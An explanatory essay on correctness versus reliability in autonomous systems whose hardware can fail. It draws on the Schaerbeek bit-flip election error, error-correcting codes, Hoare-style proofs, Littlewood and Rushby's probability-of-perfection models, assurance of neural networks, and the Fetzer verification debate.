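# Correctness and Reliability in Autonomous Systems Whose Hardware Can Fail

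## Hardware faults and what programs assume about their host

A correct program can still give wrong results if the machine running it fails. A memory chip can change a stored value, and a processor can return a wrong sum. Dependable computing, the branch of engineering that deals with such faults, distinguishes correctness from reliability. A program is correct if it meets an exact statement of its task on every allowed input, given a stated model of the machine it runs on. Reliability is the probability that the running system, including the machine, performs its required function for a stated time under stated conditions. The distinction matters for autonomous systems such as driverless cars, spacecraft and robots because often nobody checks a number before the machine acts on it.

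One of the better documented cases comes from Belgium's federal election of 18 May 2003. Voters in Schaerbeek, a municipality of Brussels, voted by computer. A magnetic card recorded each voter's choice and went into an electronic urn, and a PC in the polling station counted the votes at closing time. Late that evening officials found that one candidate had more preference votes than the candidate's whole list had votes, which is impossible. The Collège d'experts, a panel that Belgium's parliaments appoint to check automated voting, describes the case in its *Rapport concernant les élections du 18 mai 2003* (2003). Investigators traced the discrepancy to a single polling station and recounted its cards. The recount eliminated the discrepancy and gave the candidate 4,096 fewer preference votes.

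The main clue is that the discrepancy, 4,096, is a power of two. A bit is the smallest unit of stored information, a 0 or a 1, and a computer writes a whole number as a row of bits. The rightmost bit is worth 1 and each place to its left is worth double the one before it, so the thirteenth is worth 2 to the 12th power, or 4,096. A counter at 300 reads 0000100101100 in thirteen bits. Changing the first 0 to a 1 makes it 4,396. One changed bit therefore explains the whole discrepancy, whereas an error of arbitrary size would seldom be a power of two, since only 13 of the whole numbers from 1 to 5,000 are.

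The panel also read the relevant source code and found no instruction that could have produced the jump. It tested the PC's memory, closed the polling station's count again and simulated votes for the candidate, but could not reproduce the error. It concluded that a spontaneous, random inversion of one bit was "very probably" the cause.

The panel named no physical cause for the inversion. In a popular account, the Mail & Guardian's *Cosmic rays could mean fried chips* (2007), technicians blame cosmic rays, the fast particles that reach Earth from space. The article also misreports the 4,096 votes for one candidate as 4,096 extra voters. In a talk reported by Gizmodo, the engineer Bharat Bhuva said more cautiously that a cosmic ray "could have" caused the error, and that researchers usually reach such a verdict by ruling out everything else first. The number is strong evidence of a flipped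 bit, but the claim that a particle flipped it is only a plausible guess, because no instrument recorded one.

### From fault to failure

The host of a program is the physical computer it runs on, including its memory and processors. Memory holds bits, typically as a small electric charge or as the state of a tiny circuit. A processor fetches bits from memory, calculates with them and writes the results back.

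Not every flipped bit does harm, and engineers distinguish between faults, errors and failures. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a failure as the event in which a system's service departs from correct service. An error is a part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized" cause of an error. This definition of a fault fits Schaerbeek well, since the error was visible in the count and its cause is a hypothesis.

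Take a small delivery robot, and let three bits flip in its memory on the same afternoon.

- The first flip hits a camera image that the program has already processed. The next image overwrites it a fraction of a second later. There was a fault and there was an error, but nothing ever read the wrong bit, so there was no failure.
- The second flip hits the robot's map. The memory hardware notices the wrong bit when the program next reads that part of the map, and repairs it before the value reaches the program. Again there is no failure.
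- The third flip hits the steering command, which the program stores in hundredths of a degree. The value was 150, or 1.5 degrees. The flip changes the thirteenth bit, the value becomes 4,246, and the steering motor reads it before the program writes a new one. The motor is an actuator, a part through which a machine acts on the physical world, and it now tries to turn the wheels by more than 42 degrees.

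Avižienis and colleagues give the same two reasons why an error may not cause a failure. The system may contain redundancy, meaning spare information or parts that stop the error. Alternatively, the program may never need the wrong value or may overwrite it in time.

The chain also repeats from one level to the next, because a component's failure is a fault for the larger system that contains it. In Schaerbeek, the polling station's PC failed by delivering a wrong count. For the system that added up the polling stations' counts, this was an external fault, and the wrong count went straight into the official record of the totals. The chain stopped there because the total was absurd. Both the local election office and automated checks at the interior ministry caught it, and the recount left the election result unaffected. Catching the error was partly luck, since a flip in the counter's fourth-lowest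 bit would have changed the count by only 8 votes, and a candidate with 8 votes too many would probably have looked ordinary.

### Soft errors, hard errors and design bugs

A soft error is a wrong bit in undamaged hardware. JEDEC, the semiconductor industry's standards body, has a test for errors that "require no more than re-reading or re-writing to correct". Radiation and electrical disturbance are common causes.

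A hard error comes from a lasting physical defect. The components distributor DigiKey lists short circuits, broken connections and flaws in the silicon or the chip's package among the causes. Some defects are present when the chip leaves the factory, and others develop with age, heat or electrical stress. Rewriting the bit does not help for long, because the defect remains and tends to corrupt the same location again. Intermittent errors fall between soft and hard errors. For example, a memory location may work at room temperature but fail more often when the chip is hot.

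Processors, like software, can also have design bugs, where the machine works as designed but the design is wrong. Manufacturers call these bugs errata and publish lists of them. Avižienis and colleagues note that the lists typically keep growing throughout a processor's life. A spare chip of the same model offers no protection because it has the same bug.

The three are hard to tell apart from the outside. An error that nobody can reproduce may come from software as well as hardware. Avižienis and colleagues point out that most of the bugs left in large, complex software are elusive. Such bugs appear only under rare combinations of circumstances and look much like passing physical disturbances. (For that reason their paper uses "soft error" more broadly than JEDEC's test does, and includes errors from elusive bugs.) The failed attempts to reproduce the Schaerbeek error are therefore weaker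 evidence for a flipped bit, because a rare software bug would explain them about equally well. The case for the flip has to rest on the size of the error, which was a power of two, and on the panel's reading of the code. The panel read the code in detail, but they did it by eye in a matter of days and did not prove that the code was free of bugs.

### Counting failures

Any one chip rarely fails, so engineers measure failure rates in FIT, short for "failures in time". One FIT is one expected failure per billion hours of operation. The word "failure" is loose here, because a memory chip's FIT rate often includes soft errors, many of which never become failures in the stricter sense above.

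Suppose that a device has a rate of 1,000 FIT, a round number for the sake of the arithmetic. (Measured rates for real memory vary widely.) That is one failure per million hours. A year has about 8,766 hours, so

1,000,000 ÷ 8,766 ≈ 114 years per failure.

The owner of one such device can reasonably forget about the problem, but the maker of ten million of them cannot. The fleet runs for 10,000,000 × 24 = 240 million hours every day, which at one failure per million hours gives 240 failures a day.

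Both results describe the same device. The 114 years expresses an average failure rate, not a lifespan. The device will probably wear out or be scrapped long before then, and it could also fail tomorrow. If the rate stays constant, the chance of at least one failure in a given year is a little under 0.9 percent. The rates of devices in the same machine add up, so a robot with twenty such devices has a total rate of 20,000 FIT, or about one failure every 5.7 years.

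### How memory repairs a flipped bit

The standard defence in memory is an error-correcting code, or ECC. The hardware stores a few extra check bits with each piece of data and, according to the chip company Tezzaron, recomputes and compares them whenever something accesses the data. These few bits can be enough to both detect an error and locate the wrong bit. Since a bit has only two possible values, the hardware can then correct the error by flipping it.

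The mathematician Richard Hamming published the classic scheme in 1950. Its smallest useful version, the (7,4) code, protects four data bits with three check bits, seven in all. Number the positions from 1 to 7. Positions 1, 2 and 4 hold the check bits, and the data go into positions 3, 5, 6 and 7. Each check bit looks after a group of positions:

- check 1 covers positions 1, 3, 5 and 7;
- check 2 covers positions 2, 3, 6 and 7;
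- check 4 covers positions 4, 5, 6 and 7.

Every group must contain an even number of 1s. For the data 1011, positions 3, 5 and 7 hold 1, 0 and 1, which is already even, so check bit 1 is 0. Positions 3, 6 and 7 hold three 1s, so check bit 2 is 1. Positions 5, 6 and 7 hold 0, 1 and 1, so check bit 4 is 0. Suppose the bit in position 6 then flips.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
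| Role | check | check | data | check | data | data | data |
| Stored | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| After the flip | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

When the hardware reads the word, it counts the 1s in each group again. Group 1 has two, which is even, so it passes. Group 2 has three and group 4 has one, which are both odd, so they fail. The numbers of the failing groups add up to 2 + 4 = 6, so position 6 is wrong. The hardware flips that bit back, and the data are 1011 again.

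This works because every number from 1 to 7 can be written in exactly one way as a sum of distinct numbers chosen from 1, 2 and 4. Position 6 belongs only to groups 2 and 4, and it is the only position where a single flip changes the parity of exactly those two groups. The method also works for the check bits, so a flip in position 4 changes the parity of group 4 alone.

The scheme fails when two bits flip. If positions 3 and 6 both flip, the word reads 0100001. Groups 1 and 4 fail and group 2 passes, which points to position 5. The hardware flips position 5, which was correct, and returns 0101 instead of 1011. Three of the four data bits are now wrong, and the hardware reports a successful correction.

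One more check bit, covering the whole word, solves this problem. A single flip makes the total number of 1s odd, and two flips leave it even. If some groups fail their checks while the total is even, the hardware detects a two-bit error, raises an alarm, and leaves the data unchanged. The usual code in server memory is a larger version, with 8 check bits for every 64 bits of data. It corrects any one wrong bit in a word and detects any two.

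Industry sources disagree about how much ECC helps. Tezzaron cites a correction rate of 90 percent or better, while the 2004 Design & Reuse article *Soft errors become hard truth for logic* credits ECC with cutting soft errors in memory by several orders of magnitude. Neither figure can hold for every memory, because the benefit depends on how often two bits flip in the same word.

The error-correcting code cannot repair two wrong bits in one word. A computer that detects them will often stop the program, which is less safe for a robot in traffic than for a spreadsheet. Three wrong bits in one word can look like a single error, and the hardware then makes a false repair, as in the example above. If a word goes unread for months, a second bit can flip before the first error is detected, so many systems "scrub" their memory by reading through it at intervals and fixing single errors.

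The largest gap in the code's protection is that it covers a value only from when the hardware writes it until the hardware reads it. If the processor adds 2 and 2 and gets 5, the memory will store the 5 with valid check bits. Engineers call a wrong result that no check reports silent data corruption. The 2004 article found no quick fix for logic, the circuits that calculate, comparable to ECC for memory, and designers who need to protect logic have to use more resource-intensive methods, such as running several copies of a computation and taking the majority result.

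### What a proof of a program takes for granted

A specification is an exact statement of what a program must do. For the counting program in Schaerbeek, it might require that when the polling station closes, each candidate's counter equals the number of stored votes for that candidate. A specification can be wrong if it leaves out something people needed, and careful programming will not fix that.

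A formal proof that a program meets its specification is a series of logical steps, each following from earlier ones by fixed rules. Another program can check these steps. The proof covers every allowed input, even when there are infinitely many, whereas testing covers only the inputs someone tried.

A short argument shows that the vote counter is correct. The program sets every counter to 0 when the station opens. At closing time, it goes through the stored votes one by one and adds 1 to the counter of each candidate a vote names. If the counters are right after some number of votes, they are still right after the next one, because the program adds 1 exactly where it should. The counters are right at the start, when no votes have been counted, so they are right at the end, however many votes there are.

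Every step of that argument is sound, but a PC running this program could still report 4,096 votes too many, because the argument depends on the host keeping a counter's value until the program changes it. On the panel's hypothesis, the bit flipped sometime between the start of the program in the morning and the closing of the station. The program left the counters at 0 in memory for most of that day, and the proof depends on their still being 0 in the evening.

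Avižienis and colleagues call this kind of reliance trust, which they define as accepted dependence, and they add that the acceptance may be "unthinking". In their sense, a system trusts a component to the extent that it has no way to tolerate the component's failures. The Collège d'experts found that the Schaerbeek software had no second count and no cross-check of its totals, so by that measure it trusted the PC's memory almost completely.

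## Correctness and reliability as two different properties

The proof that the vote counter is correct is either valid or invalid. Reliability is a matter of degree, because it depends on how often physical machines fail, as the PC in Schaerbeek did.

### Partial and total correctness

In *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* (1969), Hoare introduced a notation for exact statements about programs. He wrote P{Q}R, where Q is a program, P is a condition on its inputs and R is a condition on its results. This means that if P is true when Q starts, R will be true when Q finishes. P and R together form the specification.

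His example is a program that divides x by y through repeated subtraction. It starts with a remainder r equal to x and a quotient q equal to 0. As long as r is at least y, it subtracts y from r and adds 1 to q. To divide 17 by 5, it takes r from 17 to 12, then 7, then 2, and stops with q = 3. Hoare proved that when the program finishes, r is smaller than y and

x = r + y × q.

The argument has the same form as the one for the vote counter. The equation holds at the start, and each pass preserves it by subtracting y from r and adding 1 to q.

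The proof covers all non-negative whole numbers, including y = 0, for which the program keeps subtracting 0 and never finishes. The theorem is still true because it concerns only runs that finish. Partial correctness, which Hoare called "conditional" correctness, means that every result the program delivers meets the specification. A totally correct program also finishes on every allowed input. The division program becomes totally correct once the specification rules out y = 0, since r then falls by at least 1 on each pass and cannot fall below 0. A robot's control program normally runs until someone switches it off, so the requirement to finish applies to each cycle of reading the sensors, calculating and sending a command.

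Correctness also depends on the model of the machine. Every computer has a largest number it can represent, and designs differ in how they handle a result that exceeds it. On a toy machine whose largest number is 3, the sum 3 + 1 might stop the program, give 3, or give 0. Hoare pointed out that a proof using one of these rules may not hold on a machine that follows another.

Hoare thought that proofs could also cover the compiler, which translates the program into machine instructions, and the logical design of the circuits. People could then predict the program's results with a confidence "limited only by the reliability of the electronics". Some philosophers and engineers dispute that any proof can establish how a physical machine will behave. Even on Hoare's view, the proofs don't establish how reliable the electronics are, so that needs a separate measure.

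### Reliability over time

According to Avižienis and colleagues, a system can fail to give correct service either because it violates its specification or because the specification describes the intended function badly. A totally correct program can therefore be unreliable even on a perfect machine.

For a system with a constant failure rate λ, the probability of running for a time t without failure is

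R(t) = exp(−λt).

The formula comes from dividing t into n short intervals. The chance of a failure in each is about λt/n, so the chance of surviving them all is (1 − λt/n)ⁿ, which approaches exp(−λt) as the intervals get shorter. Multiplying the chances is valid only if what happens in one interval does not affect the next, and the same λ applies throughout only if the failure rate is constant. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) makes the same two assumptions when modelling how often a protection system has to act.

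Under these assumptions, a circuit board that has worked for five years is as likely to survive the next month as a new one, whereas in real boards weak parts tend to fail early and others wear out late. A changing failure rate is easy to handle by replacing λt with the rate added up over the period. Dependence between failures is harder to handle. A hot afternoon can cause several failures close together, and the average rate then poorly describes the failures during that time.

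### An incorrect system can be the more reliable one

A system can be both correct and reliable, only one of the two, or neither. One example is a controller that opens and closes a valve 1,000 times an hour. The question is whether it will run for 1,000 hours, about six weeks, without a failure. Each time the controller has to act is called a demand. The rates below are invented to illustrate the arithmetic.

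| Program | Circumstances | Failures per hour | R(1,000 hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Very good host | 10⁻⁷ | 0.9999 |
| Correct | Host with a failing memory chip | 10⁻² | 0.00005 |
| Incorrect | Bug triggered once in 10⁹ demands, perfect host | 10⁻⁶ | 0.999 |
| Incorrect | Bug triggered once in 10⁶ demands, perfect host | 10⁻³ | 0.37 |

Now put the correct program on a more ordinary host that fails at 10⁻⁵ an hour, or 10,000 FIT. Over 1,000 hours,

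R = exp(−10⁻⁵ × 1,000) = exp(−0.01) ≈ 0.990.

For the program with the rarer bug, one failure in 10⁹ demands at 1,000 demands an hour is a rate of 10⁻⁶ an hour, so

R = exp(−10⁻⁶ × 1,000) = exp(−0.001) ≈ 0.999.

The incorrect system is more reliable. In a fleet with 1,000 of each, about ten of the correct controllers and about one of the buggy ones would fail within the six weeks.

This comparison is slightly unfair because it gives the buggy program a perfect host, and no real host is perfect. On the same ordinary host as the correct program, the two failure rates add up to 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ an hour and R drops to 0.989, which puts the correct program ahead by only a tenth of a percentage point. Halving the host's failure rate without fixing the bug would raise R to 0.994. Removing the bug is still worthwhile, but hardware is the bigger problem in this system, and would remain so unless the bug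 caused a failure more often than once in 100 million demands.

### Random and systematic failures

Safety engineers also separate failures by cause. In IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, a random hardware failure occurs at an unpredictable time because a part has physically degraded. A systematic failure follows deterministically from a mistake, for example in the design or the operating instructions, and recurs under the same conditions until someone corrects the mistake. The standard calls for calculated failure rates for random hardware failures. For systematic failures, it relies mainly on careful development methods because their rate is hard to predict.

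Software bugs cause systematic failures, so it is unclear whether a failure rate such as "once in 10⁹ demands" means anything for software. One can object that a program is deterministic. It always gives the same output for the same input and state, so its probability of failure on any particular input is 0 or 1. On this view, a failure rate for software only presents the engineers' ignorance as chance.

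The usual justification for assigning a probability of failure to a program that does not behave randomly is that its inputs arrive at random. Littlewood and Rushby define the probability of failure on demand as the chance of failure on a randomly selected demand, or the proportion of failures in an endless series of independently selected demands. Suppose a valve controller fails only when the pressure sensor reads exactly 4,095 while the valve is half closed. The code is certain to fail under those conditions, but nobody knows when they will occur. Its probability of failure on demand is the chance that a randomly selected demand presents that combination.

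The reply is convincing, but it makes the number depend on how the program is used as well as on the program itself. In a plant that runs at higher pressure, the same code might fail a thousand times as often. The exponential formula can also mislead. If a certain date triggers the bug, every controller in the fleet fails on the same day, which can't be predicted from an average rate.

For the same reason, measuring such a probability takes more than a large number of tests. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, require tests drawn at random from the mix of situations in real operation, a dependable way to tell right outputs from wrong ones, and grounds to believe that the future will resemble the past. Even then, confidence grows slowly. If a system has run for n hours without failure and nobody knows anything else about it, they put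 the chance of another n failure-free hours at about 50 percent.

That figure follows if one starts by giving every possible failure rate equal weight. After n failure-free hours, the chance of surviving m more works out at

n ÷ (n + m),

which is one half for m = n. For ten times the tested period it is 1/11, or about 9 percent.

### The probability that a program is perfect

Knowing the design changes the odds a great deal. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, if engineers have examined a system and are 95 percent confident that it contains no faults, n hours without failure make another 10n likely. A worst-case calculation supports this. It gives the fault-free case a probability of 95 percent and puts the other 5 percent on whichever failure rate makes the forecast worst. After n failure-free hours, the chance of surviving 10n more is still at least 96 percent. Most of that figure comes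 from the engineers' confidence before the test, so the forecast depends mainly on whether their judgement was sound.

Littlewood and Rushby built a theory on this combination of evidence. A proof supports the claim that a program will never fail, and operating experience supports a claim about how often it fails. They connect the two through the probability that a program is perfect, meaning that it will never have a critical failure, however long it operates. They avoid the word "correct" because engineers judge correctness against requirements that are often long and detailed, whereas perfection concerns only critical failures. A valid proof is strong evidence of perfection, alongside tests and a careful review of the specification, but it does not guarantee perfection because the specification may be flawed.

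Any given program is either perfect or not, so the objection about determinism applies here too. Littlewood and Rushby suggest thinking of the program as one random pick from all the programs that the same development process might have produced. The probability of imperfection is the share of those programs that contain a critical fault. They concede that this is harder to picture than a series of demands, and nobody can repeat a project a thousand times and count the faulty programs. They considered values between 10⁻² and 10⁻⁴ credible for well-verified software, but added that nobody had experience in assessing such numbers. A later paper, *Conservative claims for the probability of perfection of a software-based system*, derives estimates from the operating record of earlier, similar systems, which supplies some data if the new system resembles the old ones.

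The theory goes back to the assessment of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, in the early 1990s. The station has two protection systems, and either can shut down the reactor on its own. The primary system ran about 100,000 lines of code, too many for anyone to claim believably that it was perfect, and it was allowed to fail on no more than one demand in 1,000. The secondary system was hard-wired and much simpler.

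Call the complex system channel A and the simple one channel B. The reactor goes unprotected only if both fail on the same demand, which cannot happen if B is perfect. If B is imperfect, Littlewood and Rushby assume the worst, namely that it fails every time A does. With pA for the probability that A fails on a random demand and pB for the probability that B is imperfect, this gives

P(both channels fail on a demand) ≤ pA × pB.

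With two ordinary channels, multiplying the failure probabilities would be a mistake. Some demands are hard for any software, so a failure of A suggests that the demand is hard and that B is more likely to fail too. Experiments with separately developed programs have confirmed that their failures are not independent. Whether B is imperfect, however, does not vary from one demand to the next. If an assessor knows pA and pB, learning that B has a fault somewhere does not change the probability that A will fail on a given demand.

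Real assessors have only estimates of pA and pB, and the estimates can depend on each other. An assessor who sees A fail in testing may suspect that the developers misunderstood the requirements, and will then have less faith in B as well. Littlewood and Rushby gather all such shared doubts into one probability, C, and assume that a shared fault makes the system fail for certain. With PA and PB as the assessor's estimates in the absence of shared faults, the bound becomes

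C + (1 − C) × PA × PB.

In the example, C = 10⁻⁵, PA = 10⁻³ and PB = 10⁻², which gives a total of about 2 × 10⁻⁵, or one failure in 50,000 demands. Improving both channels to 10⁻⁴ would reduce PA × PB to 10⁻⁸, but the total would stay just above 10⁻⁵ because C has not changed.

This may be a good reason to distrust very strong reliability claims, or C may just be too crude. Littlewood and Rushby allow for both readings. They also describe an alternative, by Littlewood and Andrey Povyakalo, that does not need C. An assessor who is 95 percent confident that pA is below 10⁻⁴ and 90 percent confident that pB is below 10⁻⁴ can be 85 percent confident that the system's failure probability is below 10⁻⁸. The method gives no failure probability for the remaining 15 percent of doubt. In *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues extend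 the theory to a "quasi-perfect" channel, which may fail but only extremely rarely. They still regard the dependence between an assessor's beliefs as a problem.

The bound also requires a safe state that either channel can bring about alone, and the channels must share almost no equipment. A reactor can shut down, but an aircraft cannot stop in mid-air. For machines that have to keep going, Littlewood and Rushby analyse a simple monitor that watches the working channel and raises an alarm. The rate of undetected failures is then at most

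M + F × PB,

where F is the working channel's failure rate, PB is now the probability that the monitor is imperfect, and M is the rate of failures caused by shared parts such as sensors. A monitor with PB = 10⁻³ would cut the undetected failures outside M by a factor of a thousand.

Perfection in this sense must exclude hardware faults. Every physical channel fails eventually, so if hardware faults counted, pB would be 1 and the two-channel bound would be pA, the same as for channel A alone. Littlewood and Rushby ignore hardware failures for simplicity, because they judged them to be better understood than design faults, small in comparison, and easy to add to the model.

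A simple way to include hardware failures is to let h be the probability that B's hardware is out of order when a demand arrives. If this is independent of A's failures, PB + h replaces PB. In the example above, h = 10⁻³ raises the total only from 2.0 × 10⁻⁵ to 2.1 × 10⁻⁵. But hardware matters more as the proof gets stronger. If a thorough proof brought PB down to 10⁻⁴, the hardware would be ten times as likely as the design to make B fail.

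### Safety and security

Avižienis and colleagues define safety as the absence of catastrophic consequences for users and the environment. A correct component can still be unsafe. On 12 May 1997, the pilots of American Airlines Flight 903, an Airbus A300, were trying to recover from a series of stalls when their instrument displays went blank for a while. A monitor had received data showing, correctly, that the aircraft was rolling at more than 40 degrees a second. The designers had considered such values physically implausible, so the monitor treated them as a sign of a fault in the data bus, which carries data between the aircraft's systems. The bus then reset itself. Littlewood and Rushby stress that the monitor did not fail. It met its requirements, but the displays went blank when the pilots urgently needed them.

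Security concerns people who act without authorisation. Avižienis and colleagues divide it into confidentiality, integrity and availability. Security differs from reliability because an attacker does not pick demands at random. Someone who knows what triggers the valve controller's one-in-a-billion bug, and can feed the controller false sensor readings, can make it fail on the next demand. The reliability of 0.999 then no longer applies, even though the code and the host are unchanged. A correct program would survive this attack, but it might still leak a password if its specification did not forbid that.

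### What "correct" means for a learned system

Nobody can write down Hoare's P and R for the software that a driverless car uses to detect pedestrians. The input is a grid of pixel values, and no known formula specifies which grids show a pedestrian. Developers instead train a neural network, a program with millions or even billions of adjustable numbers called weights. They adjust the weights until the network does well on a large set of examples, and hope that it will do equally well on similar images. Bloomfield and Rushby note that there are no strong methods to guarantee this.

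In conventional engineering, engineers distinguish whether the specification captures the requirements from whether the program meets the specification. They expect learned components to lack a specification, so neither question can be answered for them. For example, on 18 March 2018 a self-driving Uber car in Arizona hit and killed a woman who was walking with a bicycle. In the last 5.6 seconds before the impact, its sensor systems classified her at various times as a vehicle, a bicycle, "other" and "unknown", and the system never determined where she was heading. "Bicycle" was arguably partly right, but without a specification nobody can say which label would have been correct for a person pushing a bicycle.

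The arithmetic of a neural network still has a specification, which is to multiply and add given weights and inputs in a given order. Software that does this is correct in the ordinary sense, even when the network mistakes a pedestrian for a vehicle. Hardware faults therefore remain well defined for learned systems. The hardware has caused an error if the output differs from what the same weights and inputs would produce on a sound machine, whether or not the output describes the street sensibly.

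Engineers can also specify narrow properties of a network, such as robustness, which requires that a tiny change to an image not change its label. In *Models are Central to AI Assurance*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) respond that what people really want is accurate perception. A detector that misses a pedestrian in every slightly altered version of an image is robust but useless. Bloomfield and Rushby also point out that methods for guaranteeing robustness work only for relatively simple systems, not for a car's object detector, and that formal methods can verify small networks but not those of the size that matters here.

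When the output has a specification, engineers can check each result without analyzing the network that produced it. If a language model writes a program and a conventional verification tool proves that the program meets its specification, it does not matter how the model wrote it. This works for code and some kinds of planning, but not for perception, because an autonomous car has no independent list of the pedestrians in front of it to check the network's output against.

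The perception system itself can be assessed only statistically. Its developers can estimate how often it errs, which is a reliability claim, but they don't understand the design well enough to justify 95 percent confidence that it has no faults. They must therefore rely on the slow rule that n hours without failure give even odds of another n hours without failure. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that statistically valid testing may be enough where the stakes are modest, but they say ordinary AI benchmarks do not qualify as such testing.

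Others are more hopeful that careful training, testing and restriction can make learned components trustworthy. Bloomfield and Rushby see merit in this work but do not think it amounts to assurance, and they call proposals for "Guaranteed Safe AI" speculative. In their revised report of June 2025, they note progress in linking clusters of artificial neurons to concepts that a network has learned, but still consider this some way from the understanding that assurance requires.

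They prefer to surround the network with conventional software that can support a claim of perfection. This approach suits a drone that must stay inside a certain block of airspace, because an ordinary navigation system can establish where the drone is and a simple guard can override the network when the drone strays. The guard then serves as channel B. The claim of perfection is much weaker for a guard that has to recognise pedestrians, because it probably needs its own neural network to see them. If the guard relies on the same perception system as the car, both fail when that system misses a pedestrian.

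## The argument that an unreliable host limits what can be proven

Littlewood and Rushby left hardware faults out of their definition of perfection and expected to add them back easily. Other writers have doubted that anyone can prove a running program correct, because a real computer differs from its description. Their argument has three premises.

1. A proof of correctness concerns a program on a modelled machine.
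2. A physical machine is what acts in the world.
3. That machine can depart from the model, with a probability above zero.
4. So no proof about the program yields an unconditional claim about the machine's behaviour.

In Schaerbeek, for example, a valid proof of the counting program would not have kept a bit in the PC from flipping.

The conclusion can be read as the weak claim that verification results apply to the physical machine only if it behaves like the modelled one, or as the strong claim that verifying a program on a real machine is impossible in principle. The strong claim started a bitter dispute in 1989, and most of the replies to it do not refute the weak claim.

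### Smith on models and the world

Brian Cantwell Smith made the general case in *The Limits of Correctness* (1985), a paper for a physicians' congress on preventing nuclear war. His main example is from 5 October 1960, when the American early-warning station at Thule in Greenland reported a large group of Soviet missiles heading for the United States. The people assessing the threat found an attack implausible, partly because Khrushchev was in New York at the time. The radar had picked up its own signals reflected from the rising moon. Smith attributes the false alarm to the designers' model of the sky, which left out the moon, rather than to a broken part or a program that failed to follow its instructions.

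Smith argues that a program relates to the world only through a model. Logic can establish whether the program fits the model, but there is no comparable theory of whether the model fits the world. A specification doesn't solve this problem because it is written in terms of the same model. A proof of correctness therefore shows that two descriptions agree. Smith wanted computer scientists to call this "relative consistency" and to stop using the word "correctness".

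Even a program that meets its specification may not do what the specification's author wanted. Suppose the specification for a factoring program requires two numbers A and B whose product is C. Given 14, a program that returns 1 and 14 meets the specification, although the author wanted 2 and 7. If the author then rules out 1, the program can still return −1 and −14.

Smith treated hardware as one source of trouble among several. He mentioned another American warning system, in which a faulty chip put random digits into the number of missiles sighted and caused a false alert. But he considered hardware "by far the easiest" level to get right, and thought that systems more commonly fail because their models are inadequate. A perfect host at Thule would have raised the same alarm. An unreliable host is a special case of Smith's problem, in which the inadequate model is the model of the computer.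 This case is relatively manageable because engineers can measure how often memory chips err, but they can't count the things that designers have left out of their models, as they left out the moon at Thule.

### Fetzer's two claims

James Fetzer (1988), in *Program verification*, used the argument against verification itself. He distinguished algorithms from programs. An algorithm, such as Hoare's method of dividing by repeated subtraction, is a logical structure whose properties can be proved by deduction. A program, in Fetzer's sense, is part of a physical machine and causes things to happen there, so he thought it could not be the subject of a deductive proof. He concluded that verification as a "completely reliable method for guaranteeing program performance" was not even theoretically possible.

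Fetzer's argument contains two claims. The first is that programs are the wrong kind of thing for deduction, which would make verifying them a mistake however good the hardware is. The second is that verification falls short of complete reliability, in which case it might still be reliable enough for any practical purpose. When his critics objected, Fetzer mostly defended the second claim. He said he had never called verification useless, and that people should not pursue it in the false belief that it can guarantee performance.

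Ardis, Basili and colleagues (1989), in *Editorial Process Verification*, a letter signed by ten researchers, called Fetzer's article "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous". They said he had attacked a straw man, because no one in the field promised an absolute guarantee about execution on hardware. *Can Programs Be Verified?* (2012), a University at Buffalo bibliography by William Rapaport, lists fourteen letters about the article, all published in 1989 in the journal where it had appeared.

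Fetzer replied that if he had attacked a straw man, the straw man was Hoare. Hoare had written in 1969 that "purely deductive reasoning" from a program's text could in principle reveal all the consequences of executing it "in any given environment". The logician Jon Barwise (1989), in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*, quoted this sentence without the words about the environment, and the mathematician Richard Dudley complained that the omission mattered. Barwise answered that restoring the words did not settle the question, since "environment" can mean a computer's physical surroundings or an abstract object in a theory of programming. Hoare's sentence can be read as Fetzer read it, but Hoare also wrote in the same paper that the reliability of the electronics limits confidence in a program's results, which is a more optimistic statement of the weak claim.

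### Proving the hardware correct as well

Ardis and colleagues also objected that researchers had already applied formal methods to compilers, operating systems and hardware. If a proof can cover the processor too, it may close the gap between the modelled machine and the physical one.

The Viper microprocessor is a good test of this idea because Britain's Royal Signals and Radar Establishment designed it for safety-critical uses and intended from the start to verify it formally. The designers described the chip at several levels, each less abstract than the one above. Avra Cohn's *A Proof of Correctness of the Viper Microprocessor* gives a machine-generated proof that the first two levels are equivalent. Her report on the next stage of the work cautions against careless use of the word "verification", and *The Notion of Proof in Hardware Verification* (Cohn, 1989) uses the project to discuss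 the scope and limits of formal proof.

Cohn's result relates one description of the chip to another. Adding more levels removes some design mistakes and brings the lowest description closer to the silicon, but the lowest level is still a description. Hardware verification therefore supports the premise that proofs are about models of machines. Fetzer praised Cohn's sensitivity to the issues and was surprised that she rejected his analysis. Her rejection is less surprising given that a person can insist that verification has limits without thinking it impossible.

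William Bevier, Michael Smith and William Young argued in another letter, which Barwise discusses, that the remaining gap is too small to matter. They conceded that a physical AND gate, a circuit that should output 1 only if both its inputs are 1, does not always behave like its mathematical counterpart. But they argued that denying any relation between the two means denying that mathematical models of reality can be useful at all. This is a good answer to the strong claim. Against the weak claim, it amounts to an estimate that the probability in the third premise is low, which needs evidence about real chips.

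Proofs about software usually assume that a memory cell changes only when something writes to it. Murray and van Oorschot (2018), in *BP: Formal Proofs, the Fine Print and Side Effects*, give the example of row-hammer attacks, which violate this assumption by letting a program flip bits in memory it never writes to. After a successful attack on a verified system, the proof is still valid for its model but much less useful to the system's owner.

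The hardware model can be wrong even when no part is defective. Many modern processors save time by guessing which instructions will come next and executing them early. This leaves traces in the cache, a small, fast memory near the processor, and the Spectre attack, made public in January 2018, exploits those traces. Before then, someone could have proved in a reasonable-looking model that a piece of code affects only certain parts of the cache, but the claim would have been false from the start on a real processor.

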